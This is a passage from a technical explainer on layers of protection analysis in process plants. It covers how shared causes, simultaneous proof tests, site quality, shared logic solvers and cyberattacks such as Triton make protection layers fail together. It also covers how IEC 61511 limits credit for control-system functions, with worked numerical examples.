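The effect is smaller when the test intervals differ. If staff test one layer $N$ times as often as the other, and the tests coincide whenever the less frequent one is due, the factor falls to $1 + 1/(3N)$, or 1.08 for quarterly and annual tests. The factor also applies only to failures whose probability grows between tests. An operator is no more likely to miss an alarm in the eleventh month after an instrument test than in the first, so the correction for the tank's alarm and trip would be smaller than 4/3.

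A bigger gain from staggering may come from finding shared faults sooner. The 61508 Association assumes that when a test reveals a fault in one channel, staff then check the others for it. With $N$ channels tested in rotation, this divides the common-cause contribution by $N$. For the pair of layers with PFDs of 0.01 in the earlier example, halving the common-cause contribution would remove 0.001 from the joint probability, while replacing the factor of 1.33 with 0.83 would remove only 0.00005. The larger gain depends on the test revealing the shared fault, which it won't do if the technician repeats the same miscalibration each time.

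### Layers of the same unknown quality

Sites maintain their equipment more or less well, and the difference tends to affect all the layers at a site, largely because the same managers set the budgets, staffing and standards. Take two layers whose PFDs are both 0.01 at good sites and both 0.19 at bad ones, with equal numbers of each. The average PFD is 0.1 for either layer, so an analyst who uses the average gets 0.01 for the pair. The true average is

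$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.01^2) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.19^2) = 0.0181$$

Within each site the layers fail independently, but they are dependent for an analyst who doesn't know which kind of site this is. If one layer fails, the probability that the site is a bad one rises from 50 to 95 per cent, and the probability that the other layer also fails rises from 0.1 to 0.18.

The covariance here is 0.0081, which equals the variance of the PFD across sites. The proof-test effect has the same form, with time since the last test replacing site quality. Whenever two identical layers share a condition that changes their PFDs together, and are otherwise independent, the probability that both fail exceeds the product of their average PFDs by the variance of the PFD.

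When both layers' failure probabilities depend on the quality of the site, a company with sound test records for its own site can multiply the probabilities from those records. It gets 0.0001 if the site is good or 0.0361 if it is bad. A company that takes 0.1 from a table for both layers gets 0.01, which is 100 times too high for the good site and 3.6 times too low for the bad one. Nearly all the joint failures in the combined population happen at the bad sites.

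PFDs may vary widely between sites. The 61508 Association reports that failure rates for similar components commonly vary by up to a factor of three either side of the norm, partly because of stresses where they are installed. If two layers both have a PFD of 0.02 or both have a PFD of 0.18, with equal odds, they span that range. Their joint failure probability is then 0.0164, whereas multiplying their average PFDs gives 0.01. Process Improvement Institute, the consultancy where Bridges and Dowell work, attributes nearly all of the tenfold uncertainty in LOPA inputs to how well organisations control human error in work such as maintenance and engineering. Many layers depend on the same controls, so this uncertainty raises the probability that they fail together.

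### Choosing a correction

The simplest way to correct for a shared cause is to add a common-cause term to the product of the failure probabilities. Engineers usually estimate this term with a beta factor, the fraction of an item's failures that also affect the other items in the group. IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard, uses beta factors for redundant parts, and Alijagic argues that they also suit separate layers that run on one safety controller.

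When layers have different PFDs, the beta factor has to apply to the smaller one. A fifth of the tank alarm's PFD is 0.02, but a shared cause can't have that probability because the trip's PFD from all causes is only 0.01. A fifth of the trip's PFD is 0.002, which raises the joint probability from 0.001 to about 0.0028, so the tank overfills about once in 3,600 years instead of once in 10,000. Besides multiplying, the analyst has to do one subtraction for each layer and one addition. This is worth doing whenever the analyst can name a shared cause and justify a probability for it, particularly if both layers have PFDs of 0.01 or lower.

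A fault tree is worth the effort when layers share several items, or when an item is common to some layers and not others. It can still mislead, because it contains only the shared causes that somebody thought to draw. If the analyst gives each component its average PFD, the tree will also miss the effect of simultaneous tests, even though it counts a shared gauge correctly. Signoret avoids this second error by using software to calculate each component's probability of being failed at many separate moments, combine these probabilities through the tree at each moment, and only then average over time. Somebody still has to specify the test dates, which a LOPA normally doesn't record.

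IEC added guidance on the problem to Part 3 of its standard in 2016, as an annex on multiple safety systems. Like the LOPA annex, it is informative. IEC sets conventional calculations beside accurate ones, introduces the idea of "systemic dependencies", and then presents three groups of methods that demand increasing effort:

- Semi-quantitative methods keep the multiplication and apply a corrective coefficient for proof tests performed at the same time. This is worth doing when a result is close to its target and the layers are mostly hardware. It takes a minute, but for two layers it changes the answer by a third at most.
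- Boolean methods, which include fault trees, can represent a common cause between two safety systems, staggered tests, and partial stroking, in which a valve moves part of the way to reveal some of its failures between full tests.
- State-transition methods follow the equipment as it moves between working, failed and under repair, often by running many random simulations. The annex uses them for repair crews that serve more than one system.

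A shared repair crew also makes two systems dependent, even if they have no parts in common. If both fail, one has to wait while the crew repairs the other, so they are out of service together for longer than separate calculations would show. The effect is worth modelling if the plant keeps running during repairs and repairs are long. If a valve takes a day to repair and staff test it once a year, a failure stays hidden for about six months on average, so waiting for the crew adds little to the downtime.

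Two instrumented layers with PFDs of 0.01 appear to provide a combined risk reduction factor of 10,000, which is the threshold for compulsory quantification in Part 1. If a fifth of each PFD comes from shared causes, the real factor is about 480. A company that relied on qualitative judgement here could miss this large difference, which takes a few lines of arithmetic to calculate.

### Finding a value for the shared cause

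Probability theory can convert $s$ into an accident frequency, but it cannot determine $s$. Any value from 0 to 0.01 is compatible with the PFDs of the tank's alarm and trip. A description of the design is not enough to determine $s$ either, because two layers with separate sensors, controllers and valves might have a shared-cause probability of 0.002 or 0.00002, depending on who calibrates them and what flows through the pipes.

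One site's test records are too short to help estimate $s$. Suppose that the shared cause is a hidden fault that staff would find at an annual test of both layers. An $s$ of 0.002 corresponds to one such fault in about 250 years, and an $s$ of 0.0001 to one in about 5,000 years. A plant would have a 92 per cent chance of seeing no joint failure in 20 years with the larger value, and a 99.6 per cent chance with the smaller. Yet for two layers with PFDs of 0.01, the joint probability of failure is about ten times as high with the larger value.

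Researchers therefore pool records from many plants. A hundred similar installations would reveal the fault with an $s$ of 0.002 about every two and a half years. In a project for the Norwegian petroleum industry, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) derived beta factors from operating experience, along with checklists for particular types of equipment, in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*. But a pooled average hides the difference between good and bad sites, and records on pairs of similar valves are of little use for an alarm paired with a trip, or a relief valve paired with a control loop.

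### Multiplication as an order-of-magnitude method

Defenders of plain multiplication, including Bridges and colleagues, claim only that it is accurate to within an order of magnitude. Process Improvement Institute tells its readers not to "believe the math as black and white". On this view, a correction factor of 4/3 is pointless when a tabulated PFD of 0.01 might really be 0.1 or 0.001.

Most of the effects described above do fit within a factor of ten. Simultaneous tests of two or three layers raise the joint probability by a third or by a factor of two, shared quality raises it by 1.8 in the example, and the shared cause raises it by 2.7 when the PFDs are 0.1. The exception is the pair of layers with PFDs of 0.01, where the factor is 21. Solving the shared-cause formula for $s$ shows how much sharing the defence can survive:

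| PFDs of the two layers | Product | Shared cause that doubles it | Shared cause that multiplies it by ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.012 (12% of each PFD) | 0.1 (all of each PFD) |
| 0.1 and 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0011 (11% of the smaller PFD) | 0.01 (all of the smaller PFD) |
| 0.01 and 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 (1% of each PFD) | 0.0009 (9% of each PFD) |
| 0.001 and 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 (0.1% of each PFD) | 0.000009 (0.9% of each PFD) |

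If either layer has a PFD of 0.1, dependence between the two can cause an error of at most a factor of ten. The defence is therefore sound for such pairs, including the tank's alarm and trip, although a tenfold error would still matter to a company whose estimate only just meets its target. The defence is much weaker for two layers with PFDs of 0.01, where a shared cause of 9 per cent takes the error outside the claimed accuracy. It is also weak for long chains of layers with high PFDs. Three layers with PFDs of 0.1 have a product of 0.001 but could fail together with a probability of 0.1.

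Pessimism elsewhere in the study can make up for the missing covariance when layers are weak, but may not when they are strong. The 61508 Association observes that industrial databases tend to overstate failure rates because they include more than random hardware failures. Bridges and colleagues describe teams that assume a catastrophic loss of containment as soon as the pressure passes the relief valve's setting, although they would not expect a vessel in good condition to rupture below three or four times its maximum allowable working pressure. If the true PFDs are half the tabulated ones, and the shared cause still accounts for a fifth of each, two layers listed at 0.1 fail together only 16 per cent more often than the LOPA product, but two listed at 0.01 fail together ten times as often. Overestimating the consequence of one scenario also does not offset the missing covariance in another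 whose consequence the team assessed correctly.

Errors of a factor of ten in each direction do not cancel, even when they are equally common. Suppose that a table gives a PFD of 0.01 for each of two layers, but the true PFD of both is 0.001 at a quarter of sites, 0.01 at half and 0.1 at the remaining quarter. The average probability that both layers fail is then 0.00255, about 25 times the tabulated product of 0.0001, and the worst quarter of sites contributes nearly all of it. If quality varied independently between the two layers, the average would be about nine times the tabulated product. The rest of the increase arises because a site that neglects one layer also neglects the other.

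The defence therefore relies on the LOPA tests to keep $s$ small. For two layers that each have a PFD of 0.01, an analyst would have to detect and reject any shared cause that produces more than about a tenth of either layer's failures, usually without a numerical estimate of $s$.

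## Separating the control system from the safety instrumented system

How much two layers share depends partly on how the company builds the plant. The BPCS and the SIS could share a lot, because both read sensors, run software and move valves, often on the same vessel. A BPCS failure is also the initiating event in many scenarios, so anything that disables both systems can start an accident and remove a defence against it at the same time.

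### Why a plant has two systems

Operators and engineers often change the BPCS to move a set point, tune a loop or make a new product. The SIS changes far less often, and few functions need it. *Applying the Latest Standard for Functional Safety* (Foord, Gulland and colleagues, 2004) gives figures for a fairly typical offshore gas platform. Of 300 functions, 281 needed no SIL, 18 needed SIL 1 and one needed SIL 2. A company that put all 300 in one system would have to engineer those 281 more strictly than necessary, or prove that they could not interfere with the other 19.

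The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017), a guide for companies that buy control and safety systems, gives five reasons for keeping the two apart:

1. Fewer common-cause and systematic failures affect both systems.
2. Staff can change, test and maintain the BPCS more freely.
3. Assessors can validate the SIS more easily.
4. The company can restrict access to the SIS and defend it against cyberattack, and revisions to the BPCS do not affect it.
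5. The company needs less analysis to show that both systems are properly designed and managed.

The last reason describes a trade. The company pays for a second set of equipment and in return has less to prove.

Separation has to cover every route by which a problem in one system could reach the other. *IS/IEC 61511-2* (2003), the Indian edition of IEC's guidance, lists field sensors, final elements, logic solvers and wiring. LMU's *OT Security Notes* (2026), teaching notes on industrial security, add power supplies, input and output cards, networks, shared code, and engineering and maintenance staff. Another route is the engineering workstation, the computer engineers use to program the controllers.

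Wiring is a hazard mainly for trips that need power to act. If a technician disconnects the wrong cable, such a trip stops working and nobody notices, so the IEC guidance suggests separate cables and junction boxes for the SIS. The second edition of the standard dropped the rule that each field device must have its own wiring to the logic solver. Derbyshire (2016), in *The long awaited IEC 61511 edition 2*, expects this change to have a negligible effect because engineers never counted the wiring in their PFD calculations. That is a good reason to expect the calculated PFD to stay the same, but it doesn't show that wiring rarely fails.

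### What the standard requires

Clause 11.2.4, the main rule on separation, applies when the company does not intend to build the BPCS to IEC 61511, which is usually the case. The first edition, reprinted in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/IEC 61511-1* (2009), requires the BPCS to be separate and independent as far as the functional integrity of the SIS requires. The second edition instead requires designers to make the SIS separate and independent, but only as far as its safety integrity requires.

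The clause therefore sets a result and leaves the amount of separation to the company. Its notes allow the two systems to exchange operating information, and even to use the same devices, if a BPCS failure cannot compromise a SIF. (Shared sensors and valves need further analysis under clause 11.2.10 when their failure would also create the demand.)

Most data flows from the SIS to the BPCS, so that operators can see what the SIS is doing. Marszal writes that bypass and reset commands routinely go the other way. Bypasses disable a trip for testing or repair, and resets allow a restart after a trip. A mistaken bypass command leaves the plant without that trip's protection, so designers have to protect the signal, for instance with a hardwired switch. A display that shows the wrong pressure is less serious, unless an operator relies on it to respond to an alarm.

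Clause 11.2.9 is broader and vaguer. It requires designers to consider every aspect of independence and dependence between the SIS and both the BPCS and the other protection layers, but does not specify what they must conclude. IEC's guidance allows incomplete separation in some circumstances, particularly when a failure of the shared equipment would not cause a demand on the SIS. The company must then build the shared equipment to the standard.

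A note to clause 11.2.2 gives a more usable test. Independence is adequate if neither a failure of a non-safety function nor access to its programming can cause a dangerous failure of a SIF. Marszal applies the test to an alarm that sounds when a shut-off valve has not moved as commanded. Engineers often wire the valve's position switches into the SIS and put the alarm logic there too, although the alarm is not part of the SIF. He advises keeping the alarm's wiring and logic separate from the trip's. If the alarm could still interfere with the trip, it has to meet the trip's SIL.

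A company may also avoid the separation rule by building its BPCS to IEC 61511. Marszal sees virtually no reason to do so, because staff would need management-of-change paperwork for every new set point, which would make the plant almost impossible to run.

### Four architectures

Engineers usually sort arrangements of logic solvers into four types. The second column of the table follows The 61508 Association, and the third lists what the company must still demonstrate for each arrangement.

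| Architecture | What the BPCS and SIS share | What the company must show |
|---|---|---|
| Air-gapped | No controllers, networks or workstations | Nothing else, such as the power supply or a maintenance error, disables both |
| Interfaced | A data link between the logic solvers, typically a simple serial connection | No message or fault on the link can stop or bypass a SIF |
| Integrated | A network, and often a workstation and types of hardware | Network faults cannot stop a SIF, and nobody can alter the SIS by accident while working on the BPCS |
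| Common | A logic solver, and sometimes its processor, input/output network and rack | Control software cannot disturb safety software, and staff can work on one without affecting the other |

An air gap between the control system and the safety instrumented system removes the electronic routes between them but does not prove that they are independent. The two systems usually come from different suppliers with different design teams, which, in the Association's view, gives some assurance that common causes have been dealt with "implicitly". This assumes that the suppliers have not made the same mistakes. A supplier of an integrated system has to address the shared causes explicitly, usually by building different hardware or software into the two halves, and an outside body certifies the result. The buyer of an integrated system may therefore have more evidence about the differences between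 the two halves, even if there are fewer of them.

Integrated systems keep separate controllers, which can be placed in different rooms so that one fire or source of electrical interference is less likely to reach both. They also allow the SIS to have its own security zone behind a firewall. A shared workstation weakens this separation because it must connect to both zones. The Association accepts a shared workstation with access protection for the safety program, and notes that companies can buy two if they prefer.

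With a common architecture, the control and safety programs may run on the same processor. Designers separate them in software and use safety messages that carry their own error checks, so that the receiver can detect corruption on an untrusted network. This architecture makes it harder to separate the systems physically for maintenance and to show that the programs are independent. The Association thinks it may sometimes have advantages but warns that it can require significant extra technical and organisational measures. In 2017, the Association found that there were still few common systems, while integrated systems were becoming more widespread.

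With an integrated or common system, a single contractor may also design, program and test both the control and safety halves. An engineer who misunderstands how the reactor behaves can then build the same mistake into both. The Association recommends separate SIS documents and test procedures, preferably separate design teams, and enough independence among the testers.

Certification does not help much in choosing between the four. According to the Association, systems of every type, from those with an air gap to those with a shared processor, come with third-party certification to IEC 61508.

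### The dispute over integration

HIMA, a safety-system specialist, argues for keeping control and safety platforms separate and diverse. Automation World's *Triton Attack Highlights Need to Separate Safety and Control* (2018) reported its argument a month after news broke of an attack on a plant's SIS. HIMA has a commercial interest here, since a plant that follows its advice needs a specialist safety system. Marszal, of Kenexis, also opposes combined systems. Kenexis sells consultancy and software for managing an SIS, so its interest is less direct.

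The first argument for integration is that it simplifies maintenance. If both systems use the same technology, technicians learn one set of tools and stock one set of spares. *IS/IEC 61511-2* supports part of this argument, noting that identical technology reduces the likelihood of maintenance errors, particularly when the alternative is a product the site has never used. Supporters also expect fewer interface faults, because nobody has to translate data between two manufacturers' controllers or keep them matched after every change.

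The other attraction of a shared controller is better diagnostics. The BPCS can compare the SIS's readings with its own to detect a stuck sensor. A plant can also get this benefit with separate controllers. The IEC guidance describes sending the SIS sensor's signal to the BPCS through an isolator, which stops electrical faults from travelling back.

Manufacturers that sell both kinds of system have a commercial interest in integration. In the headline announcing a SIL 2 safety controller, Emerson (2025) promised both streamlined integration and superior safety. Yokogawa sells a control system, CENTUM VP, and a safety system, ProSafe-RS. When Yokogawa announced new security certifications for its products, SecurityBrief US observed that buyers increasingly rely on third-party assessments instead of suppliers' own claims.

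The technical objection to buying the BPCS and SIS controllers from one product family is that they may share firmware, the software a manufacturer builds into a device. The shared code might be an operating system, a network driver or a date-handling routine. Hardware usually wears out one unit at a time, but a firmware fault is present in every copy from the start, and the same input can trigger it in all of them. A malformed network message that freezes the BPCS controller could freeze the SIS controller in the same second, and a redundant copy of either would freeze too.

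Some shared faults are not dangerous, because a well-designed safety controller shuts the plant down when it detects an internal fault. The dangerous ones leave the controller unable to trip while it still appears to work, and even rare ones can matter. For example, the fuel tank's trip has a PFD of 0.01. If one control failure in 100 comes from a firmware fault that also disables the trip, the trip's PFD after a control failure is about 0.02, twice the value in the LOPA.

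For this reason, IEC's guidance allows identical technology for SIL 1 to SIL 3 only if the company considers the common causes and reduces their likelihood. It describes diverse technology as especially valuable at SIL 3 and SIL 4. For a SIL 1 trip with a PFD of 0.1, the same firmware fault would raise the PFD only to about 0.11, and avoiding maintenance errors could easily lower it by more than that increase.

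### Cyberattack as a shared cause

Unlike a power cut or a plugged pipe, an attacker can look for what the layers share and choose to defeat them at the same time. Clause 8.2.4 of the second edition of IEC 61511 made a security risk assessment of the SIS compulsory. Derbyshire welcomes the attention to cyberattack but criticises the standard for requiring companies to identify threats without also pointing them to the later work of engineering and maintaining defences. The standard does refer readers to three guidance documents, including part of IEC 62443, a series of standards on industrial security that covers that work.

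The best-known attack on an SIS took place in 2017. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, an employee of a Russian defence research institute and his co-conspirators hacked a refinery outside the United States between May and September of that year. They installed the Triton malware on a Schneider Electric safety system. They had designed the malware to stop the system from protecting the refinery while everything appeared normal, but it caused a fault, and the system automatically shut the refinery down twice. No court has tested these allegations, which come from an indictment.

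Chemical Processing's *What Happens When Malware Targets Process Safety Systems?* describes how attackers came through a plant's control system, which had some connection to the safety system, and gained remote access to the SIS engineering workstation. From there they tried to reprogram the SIS controllers. The usual drawing of a SIF shows only the sensor, logic solver and valve, so an analyst who compared only those parts would have missed the workstation.

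The safety controllers in the Triton attack were from the Triconex family. Control Global's *Implications of the Triconex safety system hack* concludes that triple redundancy is not cyber security. Three processors that vote on every decision protect against the failure of one, but an attacker who replaces the program replaces it in all three. Triton is a single case, so it shows that such an attack is possible but not how often attacks will occur. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) warned that the group responsible was still active against the energy sector.

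### Adding attacks to the LOPA formula

Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi (2020), in *Cyber LOPA*, worked out what attacks do to the required reliability of an SIS. Let B and S stand for the failure of the BPCS and the SIS, from any cause. Their accident frequency has the form

$$f = D_1 \times P(B \text{ and } S) + D_2 \times P(S)$$

$D_1$ is the frequency of demands that the BPCS could have stopped, and $D_2$ is the frequency of demands caused by physical failure of the BPCS, both after credit for the other layers. Ordinary LOPA replaces $P(B \text{ and } S)$ with $P(B) \times P(S)$. Cyber LOPA keeps the joint probability and calculates it from both physical failures and attacks, but still treats all the other layers as independent.

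An attacker can disable the SIS directly, with probability $a$, or take over the BPCS first and then use the data link to reach the SIS, with probability $b$ once the BPCS is compromised. The second route may be easier if the SIS is well defended, because the SIS accepts messages from the BPCS.

The example is a simulated chemical reactor with industrial control equipment at Qatar University. An overflow could kill two or more people, and the target is one overflow in a million years. Tantawy and colleagues estimate a probability of 0.033 for a direct attack on the BPCS. The SIF then needs these risk reduction factors:

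| What the calculation includes | Required factor |
|---|---|
| Physical failures only, as in ordinary LOPA | 113 |
| Attacks on the BPCS, with a perfectly secure SIS | 117 |
| Direct attacks on the SIS as well ($a$ = 0.003), with no link between the systems | 179 |
| The same attacks, with a link that attackers can cross ($b$ = 0.0426) | 500 |

Setting the link to zero in both directions in the paper's formula gives the 179, and the other three values come from the paper. The requirement rises steeply because attacks alone account for about 77 per cent of the tolerable accident frequency in the last row, leaving 23 per cent for physical failures. A SIF with a factor of 113 would let the reactor overflow about 1.8 times as often as the target allows. Both 113 and 500 are within SIL 2, so a company that specified only the SIL would not notice the difference.

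If $a$ exceeds about 0.0067, attacks use up the whole tolerable frequency and no SIF can meet the target, however reliable its hardware. Even without direct attacks, the limit for $b$ is about 0.13. Tantawy and colleagues chose 0.0426 for $b$ as a design requirement. For an attack in the opposite direction over the same link, from the SIS to the BPCS, their analysis gave 0.28. If crossing to the SIS were equally easy, the link would make the target unattainable.

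The formula may also underestimate the risk from attackers taking over the BPCS. It multiplies the frequency of takeovers, 0.01 a year, by the probability that both systems fail, although the LOPA sheet gives the BPCS no credit after a takeover. If the analyst follows the sheet instead, the design with a factor of 500 exceeds the target by about 45 per cent.

These figures depend on attack probabilities that nobody can estimate well. Tantawy and colleagues based theirs on penetration tests and a public vulnerability database, and offer them as an illustration. They acknowledge that researchers still disagree about how to assign such probabilities. A valve's failure rate stays roughly the same from year to year, but the probability of a successful attack can rise suddenly when someone publishes a method. The result is also sensitive to small errors. Raising $a$ from 0.003 to 0.004 increases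 the required factor from 500 to about 650, even if better protection of the link cuts $b$ to 0.03 at the same time. The model is more useful for comparing designs than for certifying one, because the link raises the requirement under any plausible positive values.

### Virtual controllers and the limits of a drawing

Newer control systems make it harder to see what the BPCS and the SIS share. In February 2026 Schneider Electric launched a control system whose software does not depend on particular hardware (Futrell, 2026, *Schneider Electric Launches Open Software-Defined DCS*). According to IndustryEMEA, its applications can run on controllers, on small computers near the process or in virtualized environments. Virtualization lets one physical computer behave as several. The launch is not evidence that plants are moving safety logic onto the same computers as control software. But if a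 company ran a control server and an SIS workstation on one host, a drawing of the virtual machines would show them as separate even though they shared a physical computer.

Virtualization also adds software that can fail or let attackers in. Yokogawa's *Vulnerabilities in Vnet/IP Interface Package* (2026) lists six flaws in a package that its products need to communicate over their control network from a virtualization platform. One flaw could let an attacker run their own programs, and the others could stop the communication software. The February advisory lists only versions of CENTUM VP, the control system, as related products, but in June Yokogawa widened the title to "Vnet/IP related products". The package illustrates a new kind of shared component, but the flaws do not show that any fault reached both a control system and its SIS.

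An accurate architecture drawing can still show whether a network connects the BPCS and the SIS and whether both controllers share a power supply. If no network connects them, a network attack cannot cross between them. A shared power supply is a common cause of failure. The drawing doesn't give frequencies, though, and it usually omits shared firmware, shared specifications and laptops that contractors connect to both systems.

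## Counting control-system functions as protection layers

Separating the BPCS from the SIS protects the SIS. Companies also want LOPA credit for the BPCS itself, which can stop an accident by moving a valve or sounding an alarm before the SIS has to act. But the same controller often runs both these functions and the loop whose failure starts the accident.

Kenexis illustrates the problem with a fired heater, in which liquid flows through tubes inside a firebox. If the flow stops, the tubes overheat and can burst, and their contents pour into the fire. The BPCS can appear in this scenario in three places:

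- A control loop regulates the flow, and its failure can stop the liquid.
- An alarm for high tube temperature, shown on the BPCS display, tells the operator to act.
- A "minimum fire" function detects low flow and turns the fuel valve down to a small flame.

An SIS trip backs these up by cutting off the fuel. After a trip, operators have to purge the firebox and relight it, which takes time and can spoil the product. To avoid this, some companies delay the trip, since the tubes can often survive for many minutes or longer. The minimum-fire function keeps the heater lit while somebody starts a spare pump. These companies want to count the function as a protection layer because it makes the heater safer.

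### The cap of 10

If a company has not built its BPCS to IEC 61511, it may claim a risk reduction factor of at most 10 for a BPCS layer. The 2003 edition, in the Bureau of Indian Standards reprint, required the factor to be below 10, and a company that claimed more than 10 had to design the BPCS to the standard. Neither rule covered a factor of exactly 10, although most LOPA procedures used it. Clause 9.3.2 of the second edition allows it. Derbyshire notes that this subtle change brought the standard into line with common practice.

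A SIL 1 function has to achieve a risk reduction factor above 10. Without the cap, a company could claim SIL 1 performance for equipment that had not gone through the design, testing and change control that the standard requires for a SIF. Some BPCS functions may well perform better than the cap. AIChE's *Examples of Active IPLs*, a page of the CCPS textbook, gives a range of 0.1 to 0.01 for the PFD of a BPCS in literature and industry, and uses 0.1.

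Other control-system functions may perform worse. Marszal stresses that a function can be credited with the full factor of 10 only if its components can achieve it at their actual test interval. The company also has to document the function and keep testing it, which a separate ISA standard, 84.91.03, covers.

### One function or two

The 2003 cap applied to "a BPCS" used as a protection layer, but the clause left unclear how many functions of one BPCS an analyst could count. Under one reading, the whole control system had a factor of less than 10, however many functions it performed. Under another, each function had its own factor, so three functions could have a combined factor close to 1,000.

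Clause 9.3.4 of the second edition settles the number for a BPCS that does not conform to the standard:

- If the BPCS is the initiating source, the company may claim no more than one BPCS layer in that sequence of events.
- If the BPCS is not the initiating source, it may claim no more than two.

Either way, at most two things in a scenario may depend on the BPCS. Derbyshire calls this the major difference for control systems in the new edition and expects assessors to ask for evidence that companies have followed it.

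Suppose the heater loses flow because its feed pump, which operators run from a switch in the field, fails. The BPCS did not cause the failure, so the analyst may count both the minimum-fire function and the alarm, for a combined factor of 100. If the flow control loop fails instead, the analyst may count only one of them, and in practice it has to be the alarm, because the minimum-fire function usually uses the same flow sensor as the failed loop.

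The limit works only if everyone counts alarms the same way. Chad Schaffer, an instrument and controls engineer at Burns & McDonnell, writes in *Improve Operations and Reduce Process Risk by Automating the Application of Knowledge* that some companies include the operator's response to an alarm in the credit for the BPCS, while others treat it as a separate layer. The standard's diagram of protection layers lists process alarms under both control and prevention. A company that treats alarms as separate could claim a factor of 1,000 for two automatic functions and an alarm on the same controller. Kenexis counts an alarm towards the limit if the BPCS announces it. This is the better choice because a failed controller cannot sound the alarm, and the operator may also need the BPCS screens to respond.

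### What the functions may share

Even within the limit, clause 9.3.5 requires each BPCS layer to be sufficiently independent of and separate from the initiating source and any other BPCS layer that sharing does not compromise the risk reduction claimed for it. A note lists what an assessor can consider, including processors, input and output modules, field devices, networks, operator displays, engineering tools and bypass tools. The clause does not specify which of these a company must duplicate.

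Marszal's rule of thumb is that two functions should share only the processor, and each should have its own sensor, input card, output card and final element. Two sensors wired to different channels of one input card do not meet this rule, because the channels share circuitry.

Many control systems have a second controller on hot standby, ready to take over if the first one fails. Under a second note to the clause, a hot backup is not independent of the primary, so putting one function in each controller does not make the functions independent. The two controllers share a backplane (the board that connects the cards in a rack), firmware diagnostics and the mechanism that transfers control. The transfer also happens only if the diagnostics detect a fault, so the backup does not take over if the primary freezes undetected.

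Marszal contrasts this with a safety controller, whose processors all do the same work all the time and compare their results. He considers this comparison unrealistic for the continuous calculations in a BPCS. A hot standby keeps the plant running through faults that the diagnostics catch, but it does little about hidden faults, which are the faults that make a layer fail on demand.

A BPCS programmed to mirror a SIF, so that both systems trigger the same shutdown, can also be given too much credit. Bridges and colleagues do not count the mirrored function toward the SIL claimed for the SIF if the BPCS is the initiating event.

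### Approaches A and B

CCPS described two ways of counting BPCS functions in 2001, long before IEC adopted a limit. They rest on different assumptions about a failed loop, according to *Guidelines for Counting Multiple Functions in One BPCS as IPLs*, a summary of the CCPS method by the training firm The Petro Solutions.

Under Approach A, the analyst assumes that the failure of one BPCS loop disables every other loop that uses the same logic solver. This is pessimistic, but the rule is clear and nobody has to investigate the inside of the controller. Under Approach B, the analyst assumes that a failed loop probably has a bad sensor or final element and that the logic solver still works. A second function in the same solver can then count. For the heater, the two approaches give these PFDs for the BPCS as a whole:

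| Initiating event | Approach A | Approach B |
|---|---|---|
| Feed pump fails | 0.1 (one function) | 0.01 (two functions) |
| Flow control loop fails | 1 (no credit) | 0.1 (one function) |

The choice of approach changes the risk reduction required from the SIS by a factor of ten. Suppose the flow loop fails 0.1 times a year and the company tolerates one burst tube in 10,000 years. The trip then needs a risk reduction factor of 1,000 under Approach A and 100 under Approach B.

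Approach B requires the functions to have separate sensors and separate final elements. If they share an input or output card, the second function gets no credit without sufficient performance data, because these cards can fail more often than the logic solver. The company must restrict access to the BPCS, so that a mistaken program change or a bypassed alarm is unlikely to disable both functions. Two human responses do not count unless their independence has been fully demonstrated. The analyst also needs failure, test and maintenance records covering long periods, and enough knowledge of instruments and fault trees to interpret the records.

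The numerical limits in clause 9.3.4 are the same as those in Approach B, so a company that uses Approach A is stricter than the standard requires. Schaffer nevertheless finds that Approach A is becoming more common, though he gives no figures. He attributes this to some companies not installing and operating their BPCS well enough to achieve a factor of 100 at all times throughout its life.

Schaffer also objects that if a better BPCS earns no extra credit, managers have less reason to pay for one, so they spend the money on the SIS instead. The SIS then has to act more often. Each unnecessary trip puts the equipment through a cycle of heating and cooling, followed by a restart, which is riskier than normal operation. This is a fair objection to Approach A as a guide to investment, but a weaker argument for claiming more credit, because a company can install the minimum-fire function for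 its benefits without counting it in the LOPA.

A company that cannot meet its target under Approach A can also replace the LOPA with a model of the shared parts. *Analysis of a Complex Protection Scheme with Component Sharing between Protection Layers* models a batch reactor with both BPCS and SIS functions this way, and finds that better modelling often reduces the cost of protection.

### The shared logic solver in numbers

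If two BPCS functions, each with a PFD of 0.1, share only a logic solver, the formula for a shared cause applies, with the solver as the cause. If the solver contributes 0.01 to each PFD, the other parts of each function together have a PFD of 0.0909, and both functions fail with a probability of 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0909², or 0.018. If the solver contributes 0.001, that probability is 0.011. An analyst would enter 0.1 for the pair under Approach A and 0.01 under Approach B.

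| Solver's contribution to each PFD | Probability that both fail | Approach A is too high by a factor of | Approach B is too low by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.011 | 9.3 | 1.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.018 | 5.5 | 1.8 |
| 0.026 | 0.032 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 0.05 | 0.053 | 1.9 | 5.3 |

Approach B is more accurate unless the solver causes more than about a quarter of each function's failures. But it always underestimates how often accidents will happen. With a solver contribution of 0.01, a company that only just meets its target under Approach B will have accidents 1.8 times as often as the target allows.

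The same formula explains why the standard allows no more than two functions. Marszal has recommended that limit since the 1990s and reports that fault trees support it, because two functions that share only a processor can reach a combined factor of 100, but a third cannot raise it to 1,000. With a solver contribution of 0.001, two functions give a factor of 92 and three give about 510. With a contribution of 0.01, two give 55 and three give 93. A factor of 92 is 100 for practical purposes, but 55 is 100 only to the nearest power of ten. In the second case, no number of extra functions could take the total past 100, because the shared component limits it, as Alijagic showed for layers in general.

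When a BPCS loop failure starts the accident, the analyst instead needs the share of loop failures that begin in the solver. Suppose this share is 1 per cent and the second function fails one time in ten from other causes. After a loop failure, the second function fails with a probability of 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1, or about 0.11, so the 0.1 used in Approach B is nearly right. If the share is 10 per cent, the probability is 0.19.

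A solver could do well on one of these measures and badly on the other. If its processor crashes and every loop stops, operators will notice within minutes, so such a crash adds little to the chance that the solver is already dead when a pump fails months later. But when the crash is itself the initiating event, it can upset the process and disable the alarm at once, and quick detection does not restore the alarm in time. Good diagnostics therefore do more to justify counting a second function when the initiating event is a pump failure than when it is a control loop failure.

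### Adding up control-loop failures

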